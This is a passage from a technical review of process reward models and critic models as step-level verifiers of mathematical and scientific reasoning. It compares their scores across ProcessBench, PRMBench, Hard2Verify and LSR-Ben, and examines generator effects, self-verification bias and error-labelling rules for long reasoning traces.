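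Skywork-PRM-7B fails differently, by rejecting correct solutions. It passes 82.9% of correct solutions on GSM8K but only 31.9% on OlympiadBench. Length explains part of the drop, because a PRM must accept every step to pass a solution, and correct solutions average 8.7 steps on OlympiadBench compared with 5.1 on GSM8K. If false alarms are independent across steps, the GSM8K result implies a false alarm on about 3.6% of correct steps. At that rate, the model would still pass about 73% of correct OlympiadBench solutions. Its actual pass rate implies a false alarm on about 12% of correct steps, so it is much worse at recognising correct steps on these problems.

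False alarms also lower the score on flawed solutions, because ProcessBench counts a solution as a miss if the PRM flags a correct step before the real mistake. This probably affects RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B too, since it passes 99.0% of correct solutions on GSM8K but only 43.1% on OlympiadBench.

Some of the Skywork models' false alarms come from using a GSM8K threshold on olympiad problems. With the best threshold for OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-1.5B passes 47.5% of correct solutions instead of 26.0%, but the share of errors it locates barely changes, from 15.4% to 15.3%. A better threshold can't separate good steps from bad ones when a PRM's scores for them overlap.

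### Where PRMBench gives a different ranking

The same PRMs score much closer together on PRMBench than on ProcessBench. The table lists PRMScore and two of its components beside the ProcessBench results. Simplicity covers redundant and circular steps, and soundness covers false or contradictory ones.

| PRM | ProcessBench, MATH part | ProcessBench, average | PRMScore | Simplicity | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
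| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 80.6 | 78.3 | 68.2 | 54.6 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.6 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 52.1 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 53.6 | 42.1 | 65.1 | 59.6 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 48.0 | 36.4 | 61.1 | 54.2 | 64.9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 33.4 | 28.4 | 54.4 | 46.7 | 57.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 33.8 | 26.6 | 54.2 | 47.6 | 57.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 29.5 | 31.5 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 45.7 |

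Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B beats both RLHFlow models on the ProcessBench average but comes last on PRMBench, where it scores 47.0, below the 50.0 that Song and colleagues give for random guessing. On the MATH part of ProcessBench alone, the models rank in the same order as on PRMBench, except for the two RLHFlow models, which are nearly tied on both. One would expect this, since PRMBench also uses MATH problems. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B has a higher ProcessBench average because of the olympiad parts, where it rejects fewer correct solutions than the RLHFlow models do.

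ProcessBench and PRMBench may rank models in the same order, but the gaps between models differ. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B leads Skywork-PRM-7B by 24 points on the MATH part of ProcessBench and by 0.4 on PRMBench. One reason is that Skywork-PRM-7B scores 7.5 points higher on PRMBench's simplicity category, which ProcessBench does not measure.

The same PRM behaviour can look lenient when a benchmark scores individual steps and strict when it scores whole solutions. According to Song and colleagues, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B approves 95.0% of the correct steps in PRMBench and catches only 13.0% of the faulty ones, which makes it look far too lenient. But a PRM that approves 95% of correct steps would approve every step in only about 64% of correct solutions with 8.7 steps. On OlympiadBench, this PRM passes 51.0% of correct solutions, which makes it look too strict.

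The PRMBench result for Skywork-PRM-7B is uncertain. Song and colleagues rank it with a PRMScore of 65.1, but elsewhere in the paper they report 36.2 for a Skywork 7B model, with 30.1% accuracy on correct steps and 79.7% on faulty ones. The lower score would put it last and is more consistent with the false alarms on ProcessBench.

Critic models also compare differently with process reward models on the two benchmarks. GPT-4o trails Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 11.6 points on ProcessBench but leads it by 1.3 on PRMBench, though GPT-4o may have an advantage on PRMBench because it inserted the errors. o1-mini leads Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B by 9.6 points on ProcessBench but by only 0.6 on PRMBench, where Song and colleagues ran o1-mini on 394 of the 6,216 items to save money.

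### The fall on Hard2Verify

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the first-error task of Hard2Verify. The other models with scores on both benchmarks also score lower on Hard2Verify.

| Model | Type | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify, first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 32.5 |
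| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Critic | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Critic | 58.0 | 2.5 |

Pandit and colleagues report both the ordinary average of the two accuracies and balanced F1, which together imply the underlying counts. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passed 10 of 18 correct solutions and located the first error in 23 of 82 flawed ones. The 56% pass rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 18 solutions. The 28% rate of locating errors is less uncertain, and it is less than half the model's 64.8% on Omni-MATH.

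The PRM does better when it only has to judge whether a solution contains any error, reaching a balanced F1 of 64.9. So it often gives a low score somewhere in a flawed proof without identifying the step that contains the error.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is an extreme example of a critic that rarely flags errors. Its reported scores imply that it passed 41 of the 42 correct solutions and located only 2 errors in the 158 flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues found that most of the weaker critics fail this way, and that the critics' ranking roughly matches how well they solve very hard problems. They suggest that a verifier needs some minimum problem-solving ability to check solutions. That would help explain why the older, smaller models do so badly here, although a correlation across a few dozen models is not enough to establish that solving ability is the cause.

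### LSR-Ben: science and logic

*LSR-Ben*, a 2026 benchmark from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, applies the ProcessBench method outside mathematics. Its 3,595 solutions cover four scientific areas (physics, chemistry, biology and computer science) and five logical ones: deduction, induction, abduction (finding the cause of an observation), analogy and a mixed set.

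Fifteen models from eight families, including Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and Llama, wrote the solutions. Qwen3-32B re-split the text into steps. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees marked the first error and its type. If they disagreed, each read the others' reasons and could change their answer. The researchers discarded about 15% of solutions, half the share discarded for ProcessBench. Solutions average 13.7 steps.

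The next table compares balanced F1 on ProcessBench with the average over the nine areas of LSR-Ben. The critics ran with extended thinking turned off.

| Model | Type | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM | PRM | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 56.5 | 18.7 |
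| Gemini-3.8-flash | Critic | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Critic | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Critic | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Critic | 65.9 | 36.7 |

Scores drop far more for the PRMs trained on mathematics than for the critics. VersaPRM, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on several subjects, drops only 17 points. It scores well below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on mathematics but well above it here. This suggests that the subject of the training problems explains a large part of the drop.

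A PRM can be too lenient on one type of problem and too strict on another. On abductive problems, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passes 83.2% of correct solutions but locates only 4.5% of errors. On inductive problems, which ask for the rule behind a set of number lists, it locates 43.3% of errors but passes only 30.5% of correct solutions.

The researchers also examined the mistakes that the four best PRMs and the four best critics made on flawed solutions. On average, the PRMs missed the first error in 52.7% of these solutions and flagged an earlier, correct step in 22.7%. The critics missed the first error in 26.6% and flagged too early in 28.6%. PRMs were worst at knowledge errors, such as a false fact about biology, missing 67.2% of them. A 7B model trained on mathematics may not know the relevant facts.

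### Scores in 2026

Newer critics score slightly higher than the PRMs on ProcessBench. *LSR-Ben* reports scores of 84.4 for Gemini-3.8-flash, 81.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 80.1 for GPT-5.5, all with extended thinking turned on. The highest-scoring PRM in that comparison is still Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from 2025. None of these scores beats the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024. Label noise may limit further gains, because the ProcessBench experts often disagreed on the hardest problems.

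Small critics have improved more. Qwen3-4B with thinking scores 73.6, about the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, although it was not trained specifically to judge steps. The PRM still needs less compute, since it scores a whole solution in one pass while the critic writes out a long analysis.

Differences of a few points between papers mean little. Qwen3-8B without thinking scores 59.3 in *LSR-Ben*, while *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.9 for the same model with a basic prompt and 69.9 with a more demanding one.

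A model trained without step labels can also outscore the weaker PRMs of 2024. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a Llama-3.1-8B model only on whether final answers were right, and it averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench. The two RLHFlow PRMs, which also start from Llama-3.1-8B but were trained on step labels, score 28.4 and 26.6.

Hard2Verify leaves more room for improvement. In Pandit and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5 as a critic scored highest, at 69.7, or 75.7 when prompted to label every step. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in 2025, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

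Open models are further behind. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, FARE-20B, a critic fine-tuned from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B on 2.5 million examples, scored 41.5 on Hard2Verify. They raised the score to 51.1 by changing the model's internal activations at the blank line before each paragraph of its critique. The change pushed the model towards stricter or more lenient judgements, depending on whether a small classifier predicted that the solution was correct. Much of the problem was therefore how readily the model accepted or rejected reasoning, which a developer can adjust without retraining. Even so, gpt-oss-20B without the fine-tuning scored 57.8 in Pandit and colleagues' tests, which set its reasoning effort to maximum and prompted it to label every step.

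### How much of this is about the generator

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of PRMs to judging solutions from unfamiliar models, though they add that the PRM's base model may also matter. The benchmark scores give only limited support for the unfamiliarity explanation, and comparisons between some pairs of PRMs count against it.

Comparing the two RLHFlow models comes closest to testing how the choice of training generator affects a PRM's scores. The models share a base model and a developer, but Mistral-7B wrote the training solutions for one and DeepSeek-Math-7B for the other. They score 28.4 and 26.6 on ProcessBench, and 54.4 and 54.2 on PRMBench. The averages are almost the same, although the Mistral-trained PRM leads by 11.6 points on GSM8K. The DeepSeek solutions are also about 40% longer, which somewhat confounds the comparison. Neither generator wrote any ProcessBench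 solutions, so the results show that two generators absent from that benchmark can be equally poor training sources, but not how much training on a generator included in it would help.

Changing the base model can matter more. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd were trained on the same solutions and labels, but the first started from Mistral-7B and the second from a Qwen mathematics model. Their averages are close, at 31.5 and 28.9, but the Qwen-based PRM is 14.6 points better on GSM8K and 16.1 points worse on Omni-MATH. Anyone comparing PRMs only on olympiad problems could wrongly attribute a difference like this to the generator, which is the same for both.

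Training on solutions from a related model family doesn't guarantee a good score either. Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K have the same base model. Skywork's training solutions came from Llama and Qwen models, the two families in ProcessBench, while the PRM800K model was trained only on solutions from a GPT-4-based model. Skywork-PRM-7B scores 42.1 and the PRM800K model scores 56.5. Human labels are a likely reason for the gap, and a later section covers an experiment that varies only the labels. More data didn't substitute for human labels in the Qwen team's comparison, where a PRM trained on about 265,000 samples from PRM800K did better than one trained on about 445,000 from Math-Shepherd.

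Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has an advantage because it was trained on solutions from some of the same generators, but that can't explain its whole lead over the PRM800K model. On Omni-MATH, it located the error in 419 of the 759 flawed solutions. The two generators it trained on wrote 195 of the 759. Even if it had located the error in all 195, it would still have done so in 224 of the other 564, or 40%. The PRM800K model located the error in 30% of all 759.

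Critic models serve as a rough control because they were not trained to judge any particular generator's solutions. If unfamiliar generators were the main reason PRMs score lower on a harder benchmark, critics' scores should fall much less. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 41 points lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 45 points lower and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 56 points lower. Most of the PRM's drop is therefore probably due to harder problems and a stricter standard of proof. Unfamiliar generators could still contribute, but measuring their effect requires comparing a PRM's accuracy across generators on problems of similar difficulty.

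## How accuracy changes with the model that wrote the solution

ProcessBench has most of the data for this comparison because each item lists the model that wrote the solution. A researcher can run a PRM on the benchmark once and then sort its correct and incorrect judgments by generator. The biggest limitation is that the generators come from only two families. Llama models wrote 1,066 of the 3,400 solutions and Qwen models wrote the other 2,334, by Zheng and colleagues' counts.

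| Part | Llama, flawed | Llama, correct | Qwen, flawed | Qwen, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72 | 79 | 135 | 114 |
| MATH | 234 | 116 | 360 | 290 |
| OlympiadBench | 201 | 80 | 460 | 259 |
| Omni-MATH | 234 | 50 | 525 | 191 |
| All | 741 | 325 | 1,480 | 854 |

No paper appears to have reported a PRM's accuracy separately for each model that wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues give PRM scores for each part of ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from May 2026, also separates flawed from correct solutions in its "complete" ProcessBench results, but it combines all the generators. Pandit and colleagues tested six PRMs on Hard2Verify but broke results down by generator only for three prompted models. *LSR-Ben* breaks down results by subject for 13 PRMs and by type of error for the best four.

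*LSR-Ben* would be the better dataset for comparing model families, since its 15 generators come from eight of them. But its 3,595 solutions are spread over nine subject areas, so each generator has an average of only 13 flawed and 13 correct solutions per area. The actual numbers are uneven, and some are zero. Claude-4.5-Sonnet wrote 18 correct solutions to the abductive problems and no flawed ones, while Llama-3.1-70B wrote 36 flawed solutions to the inductive problems and only 8 correct ones.

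### Splitting a ProcessBench score by generator

Accuracy has to be compared between generators within one part of the benchmark, because the set of generators differs between parts. For example, all 73 of Qwen2-1.5B's flawed solutions are to GSM8K or MATH problems, while 188 of Llama-3.1-70B's 195 are to olympiad-level problems.

Pooling the benchmark's four parts can make a PRM's accuracy seem to depend on the generator when it doesn't. The PRM that Qwen trained on PRM800K locates a smaller share of errors on each harder part, from 53.1% on GSM8K down to 29.8% on Omni-MATH. If its rate on each part were the same for every generator, it would still locate 51% of Qwen2-1.5B's errors and only 33% of Llama-3.1-70B's over the four parts combined. That gap would look like poor transfer to Llama or trouble judging strong generators, but it would come entirely from the difficulty of the problems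 on which each model made its errors.

Flawed and correct solutions also need separate scores, since their proportions vary widely with the model that wrote them. On GSM8K, 2 of Qwen2.5-72B's 23 solutions are flawed, compared with 37 of Qwen2-1.5B's 41. Under a single accuracy score, a lenient PRM would do very well on the first group and very badly on the second.

Each rate needs an error bar. The usual 95% margin for a rate p measured on n solutions is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives the margins for Omni-MATH, assuming the PRM locates half of the errors and passes 80% of the correct solutions.

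| Generator | Flawed solutions | Margin, in points | Correct solutions | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131 | ±9 | 31 | ±14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 103 | ±10 | 19 | ±18 |
| Qwen2-7B | 96 | ±10 | 35 | ±13 |
| Qwen2-72B | 71 | ±12 | 25 | ±16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | ±11 | 29 | ±15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88 | ±10 | 38 | ±13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 103 | ±10 | 29 | ±15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 92 | ±10 | 35 | ±13 |

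Pass rates are least certain for Llama-3.1-70B, which has only 19 correct solutions. Each one moves the rate by more than five points, and if the measured rate is 80%, the true rate could easily be 62% or 98%. The formula behind that range is also rough for so few solutions. If a PRM passed 15 of the 19, the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, would run from about 57% to 91%.

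The margin of error on the difference between two generators' pass rates is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so it is wider than either margin alone. For Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, it is about 22 points. If a PRM passed 85% of one model's correct solutions and 65% of the other's, chance alone could explain the gap.

This noise also affects balanced F1. Suppose a PRM passes 15 of Llama-3.1-70B's 19 correct solutions and locates the error in 60 of its 103 flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 67.0. If it rejected two more of the correct solutions, the score would fall to 62.9. A ranking of generators by balanced F1 on Omni-MATH would therefore be mostly noise unless the differences were very large.

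Grouping generators by family gives much better precision. A researcher can compare the two families by taking the Llama–Qwen difference within each of the four parts and averaging the differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The margin of error is then about 4 points for flawed solutions and 5 for correct ones, which is small enough to detect a family effect that would matter in practice.

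ProcessBench is also well suited to comparing weak and strong generators. The eight models that wrote its olympiad-level solutions form four pairs, each with a 7 or 8 billion parameter model and a 70 or 72 billion parameter model from the same line. On Omni-MATH, the four small models wrote 405 flawed and 124 correct solutions, and the four large ones wrote 354 flawed and 117 correct. With both olympiad-level parts combined, the margin of error on the difference in the share of errors located is about 5 points. Because the small and large groups have nearly the same mix of model families, any larger difference would probably reflect the strength of the generators.

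Even within a part, the comparison has a weakness because the generators did not all solve the same problems. A strong model's flawed solutions probably come from harder problems, since it gets the easier ones right. A PRM might then do worse on the large models' errors because the problems are harder. Comparing only problems that several generators got wrong would help, but would leave smaller samples.

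### Three strong models checking each other's steps

The published results that are broken down by generator come from general language models prompted to act as verifiers, and only one set of these results covers individual steps. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge every step in the Hard2Verify solutions, which the same three models had written. Each verifier therefore judged its own solutions and those of the other two models, on nearly the same set of problems.

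All three verifiers found errors easiest to catch when they were made by Claude Sonnet 4, which was also the weakest of the three at solving the problems. GPT-5 and Gemini both did worst on Gemini's errors. Since GPT-5 also struggled most with these errors, at least part of Gemini's difficulty comes from the errors themselves and not from a bias towards its own writing.

The scoring rule may exaggerate how easy Claude's errors are to catch. Because Hard2Verify also marks the steps that rest on an error as wrong, many of Claude's faulty steps may simply follow from an earlier one. A verifier that detects the original mistake can reject every step that depends on it and get credit for each. A solution with one subtle gap near the end has only one or two wrong steps to catch. First-error results for each generator would avoid this problem, but Pandit and colleagues break down only the step-level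 results by generator.

Results on correct steps varied too. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. If the benchmark's 1,080 correct steps were split evenly among the three generators, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4.5 points, and a larger one in practice because steps from the same solution tend to be accepted or rejected together. The observed gap of almost 8 points is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

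That gap may exist because Gemini more readily accepts reasoning written in its own style. Or GPT-5 may have written correct steps on problems that Gemini cannot solve, making those steps harder for Gemini to confirm. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-5 completely solved clearly more problems than Gemini did. As a verifier, GPT-5 varied least, accepting correct steps at similar rates whichever model wrote them. Claude also accepted correct steps at high rates throughout, but this reflects general leniency. Over the whole benchmark, it passed 97.5% of correct steps and 56.3% of faulty ones.

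Pandit and colleagues also compared how well each model solved a problem with how well it checked its own solution. On most problems, the model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier need not be as strong as the generator. But this is a low bar, because the two shares would be equal even for a verifier that labelled every step correct. A model does better than that whenever it flags more incorrect steps than correct ones.

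PRM accuracy would be hard to compare across generators on Hard2Verify, because the half of the data used to test PRMs probably has only about six fully correct solutions per generator. Step-level rates would be based on far more data, but they depend on the strict rule about carried-forward errors.

### Strong generators make errors that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on whole solutions. They used each of 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) as both generator and verifier, which gives 225 pairs. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics from eight test sets, 1,196 that test knowledge, and 901 that test reasoning in ordinary language.

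Each generator wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The researchers kept eight for verification, four with a right final answer and four with a wrong one where possible. The verifier saw the problem and the solution, reasoned in writing, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect. The study measured how often it accepted solutions with right answers and rejected those with wrong ones. A solution that reached the right answer through a faulty step counted as correct, so these results do not show whether a verifier can find the step where a solution goes wrong.

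Strong and weak generators fail on different problems. To control for this, the researchers measured how often wrong solutions were rejected using only problems where all 15 generators had produced at least one wrong answer, and how often right solutions were accepted using only problems where all 15 had produced at least one right answer. A simple split of ProcessBench lacks this control.

On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The same pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all the verifiers. The acceptance rate for correct solutions changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest generators. These results also held for reasoning models, for a much larger verifier (Qwen3-235B) and for different prompts.

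To explain the pattern, Zhou and colleagues read examples and then had a separate language model look for surface-level errors, such as a solution contradicting itself. These errors became less common as generators got stronger. When a strong model misses a case early on, it tends to carry the mistake through consistently, so the result reads like a good solution. A verifier can often notice that something is wrong in a weak model's solution without working out the mathematics.

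Mistakes in the test sets may well account for some of the drop from 68% to 17%, though they seem unlikely to explain most of it. If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, a strong generator's correct solution counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it is marked wrong. Restricting the test to problems where even the strongest generator gave "wrong" answers would tend to keep such problems in. The researchers used a second, model-based check to catch right answers that the automatic marker had missed, but this would not correct wrong recorded answers.

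The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the generators on it, and divided the problems into four groups. On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. Verifiers often rejected correct solutions because they made mistakes when solving the problem themselves. On the hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained such a mistake.

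This differs from ProcessBench, where PRMs find far fewer errors on the harder parts. At least two things might explain the difference. A PRM gets credit on ProcessBench only if it names the right step, which is harder in a long solution. The olympiad-level parts also leave out four of the weaker generators, whose errors may be the easiest to spot. Some of the apparent effect of difficulty may therefore come from generator strength, and comparing the small and large generators within each part would help to show this.

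The findings may apply only partly to PRMs. Most PRMs score a solution in one pass without writing out their own answer, so the explanation for false rejections does not directly apply to them, but the explanation for missed errors probably does. A PRM that has learned to recognise clumsy or contradictory text will do well on solutions from weak generators and poorly on those from strong ones, and this gap may be larger than for a verifier that can work through the problem in writing.

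Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy also rose steadily with the verifier's own problem-solving skill on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at around 65% on hard mathematics problems, where guessing would give 50%. A larger verifier of the same general kind may therefore be little better at judging a strong generator's work on hard problems.

### Checking within and across families

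Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, focused on the relationship between the model that wrote the solution and the model that judged it. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles, science questions and common sense. Each verifier judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. As in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the verifiers judged whole answers, not steps.

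Verifier gain, the measure used to summarise the results, is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right and 16 wrong, so its precision is 77% and the gain is 17 points. If it accepted 70% of the wrong answers, the gain would shrink to 6 points.

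Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the verifier came from a different model family than the solver, smaller gains when both came from the same family, and the smallest when a model checked itself. Models that solved problems more accurately accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families.

A verifier accepted wrong solutions more often when the other model's solutions were similar to its own. For 12 of the models, the researchers turned each solution into a vector with a standard text-embedding model and measured how close two models' solutions to the same problems were. The pattern held both for the 24 pairs of different models from the same family and for the 108 pairs from different families. In the cross-family pairs, the gain also fell as similarity rose. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability one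 model assigned to the other's text, showed the same trend.

A related result in *LSR-Ben* suggests what such similarity might consist of. The researchers ran solutions from different generators through Qwen3-8B and plotted the model's internal vectors at the last token in two dimensions. Solutions from different generators fell into substantially different regions. This is a reason to use many generators in a benchmark, but it is not evidence of a transfer problem. The vectors can reflect wording and layout as well as reasoning, and the researchers did not test whether PRMs were less accurate on solutions from the more unusual regions.

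Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after training them to reason. The training strengthened the family effect, making both families more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking answers from other families. It also raised solving accuracy by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3.

One reason may be that recent models already check their work as they write. The researchers searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can detect, it is likely to miss the remaining ones again.

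Lu and colleagues define "family" more narrowly than the rest of the PRM literature does. They treat Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and do the same for a base model and its trained version. The DeepSeek models are small enough that they must be the distilled ones, which DeepSeek made by further training Qwen and Llama models. Some "cross-family" pairs therefore share a developer or even a starting model. If shared training data causes the family effect, these pairs would make the effect look smaller than it is.

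### Separating strength from family

Both studies could be describing the same effect. A Qwen3 verifier that checks its own family is judging some of the strongest solvers in the study, while many solvers in other families are weaker. Strong models' errors are harder to catch, so the verifier would accept more wrong answers from its own family even if it had no bias. Lu and colleagues report averages over groups of solvers, which do not remove this difference in solver strength.

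Verifier gain also depends on how good the solver already is. The verifier from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, has a gain of 17 points with a solver that is right 60% of the time, but only 5 points with one that is right 90% of the time, even though the verifier is equally good in both cases. The rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers is therefore better evidence of bias than its gain, although the solver's strength affects that rate too.

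In the main example from *Variation in Verification*, the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the errors by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Both the generator's strength and its model family could contribute to this drop, because Llama-3.1-8B is weaker than Qwen3-32B and also comes from a different developer than the verifier. Strength is probably the main cause, because verifiers from other developers, such as Llama and Gemma models, also caught fewer errors by the stronger generators.

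The 15-by-15 grid could separate the two. If all Qwen models count as one family, 15 of the 225 pairs are a model checking itself, 44 are different models from the same family, and 166 are models from different families. A statistical model could estimate how lenient each verifier is and how hard each generator's errors are to catch, then test whether sharing a family has any further effect. Zhou and colleagues analysed the grid only by strength, and describe the work of Lu and colleagues as complementary.

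*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept their own errors. Six models each checked a shared set of wrong answers that included some from each model, without knowing who had written them. After adjusting for some verifiers being more lenient overall and some generators' errors being easier to accept, the study found that each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher if the answer was its own. The five datasets contained medical questions about images, which are far from mathematics, and the models judged whole answers rather than individual steps.

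If a verifier accepted 30% of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepted about 50% of its own wrong answers, and a ratio of 8.53 would mean about 79%. The design rules out generator strength as the explanation for this large effect, but the effect doesn't show that the models recognise or prefer their own style. A model that misreads a scan when it answers may misread it in the same way when it checks.

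There is fairly good evidence that a verifier's accuracy changes when it judges its own solutions, and that it changes with the generator's strength. There is weaker evidence that a verifier is less accurate on solutions from related models than on those from unrelated models of equal strength, because none of these studies makes the same adjustment for family. The similarity results of Lu and colleagues support this effect, but two strong models may also write more similar solutions simply because both are strong.

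Zheng and colleagues argued that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels should do worst on solutions by models it was not trained on. In contrast, the research on prompted verifiers suggests that a model does worst on errors like its own. Both effects could be present in the same PRM. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which also wrote some of the PRM's training solutions and some of the ProcessBench solutions. Training on that model's mistakes should help the PRM spot them, but inheriting the model's blind spots should make them harder to spot. Splitting the PRM's score by generator would show only the net result.

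Comparing Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the PRM trained on PRM800K is one way to separate the two effects. They have the same base model, but a GPT-4-based model wrote all of the second PRM's training solutions. If inherited blind spots matter, both PRMs should do relatively badly on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which wrote 257 of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench and 140 of the correct ones. If training on a generator's solutions matters, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B should have a larger lead over the other PRM on solutions by the models it learned from than on solutions by the Llama models.

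The olympiad-level parts have 375 flawed solutions by the two generators that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B trained on and 435 by the Llama models. At around 50% accuracy, the difference between one PRM's lead over another on the first group and its lead on the second would have a margin of error of at most about 10 points, and probably less, because both PRMs would judge the same solutions. This comparison could detect a serious transfer problem between Qwen and Llama, but not a small one.

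## Judging long solutions that correct themselves

Most ProcessBench solutions go straight from the problem to the answer in about seven steps. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long thinking trace before a short final response. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 1,920 traces of the model Nemotron 3 Super solving problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The traces averaged 13,025 tokens, or about 154 steps.

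Traces also read differently from finished solutions. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model writing a trace tries several approaches, goes back, and revises earlier assumptions. Its steps connect less well, and some guesses stay unresolved. PRMs trained on finished solutions have seen little text like this.

Length alone makes the first-error task harder. A PRM that wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, independently at each step, would pass about 92% of correct solutions of average OlympiadBench length, but only about 21% of those with 154 steps.

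### When a later step retracts an error

In an invented example, a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The table shows its trace and the steps that each of four rules would mark as wrong.

| Step | Text | Every wrong step | Only uncorrected errors | Only errors that affect the answer | Everything from the first error on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. | – | – | – | – |
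| 2 | That makes 33 + 20 = 53. | Wrong | – | – | Wrong |
| 3 | Wait, that counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so it is 47. | – | – | – | Wrong |
| 4 | As a check, the numbers divisible by neither are 100 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 50. | Wrong | Wrong | – | Wrong |
| 5 | That doesn't fit, but this method is only approximate, so drop it. | – | – | – | Wrong |
| 6 | The answer is 47. | – | – | – | Wrong |

Step 3 corrects the mistake in step 2. Step 4 uses 3/4 where it should use 4/5, and the model abandons the check without identifying this mistake. The first wrong step is therefore step 2 under the first and last rules and step 4 under the second, while under the third there is no wrong step.

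*Beyond the First Error* marks every wrong step, including those that build on an earlier mistake ("error propagation"). Steps that correct the mistake or start a sound new approach count as right ("error cessation"). *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) likewise has its judge mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) applies a similar rule to traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Annotators look for the earliest step that contains a false claim, even if the claim does not affect the result. Trying an approach and dropping it does not count as an error in itself.

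*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the last rule in the table. Each label covers the whole solution up to that step, so every label after the first error is also negative. The paper argues that later steps inherit the error, which makes their individual correctness ill-defined. That is reasonable for a solution that never recovers, but here it would label both the correction and the right answer negative.

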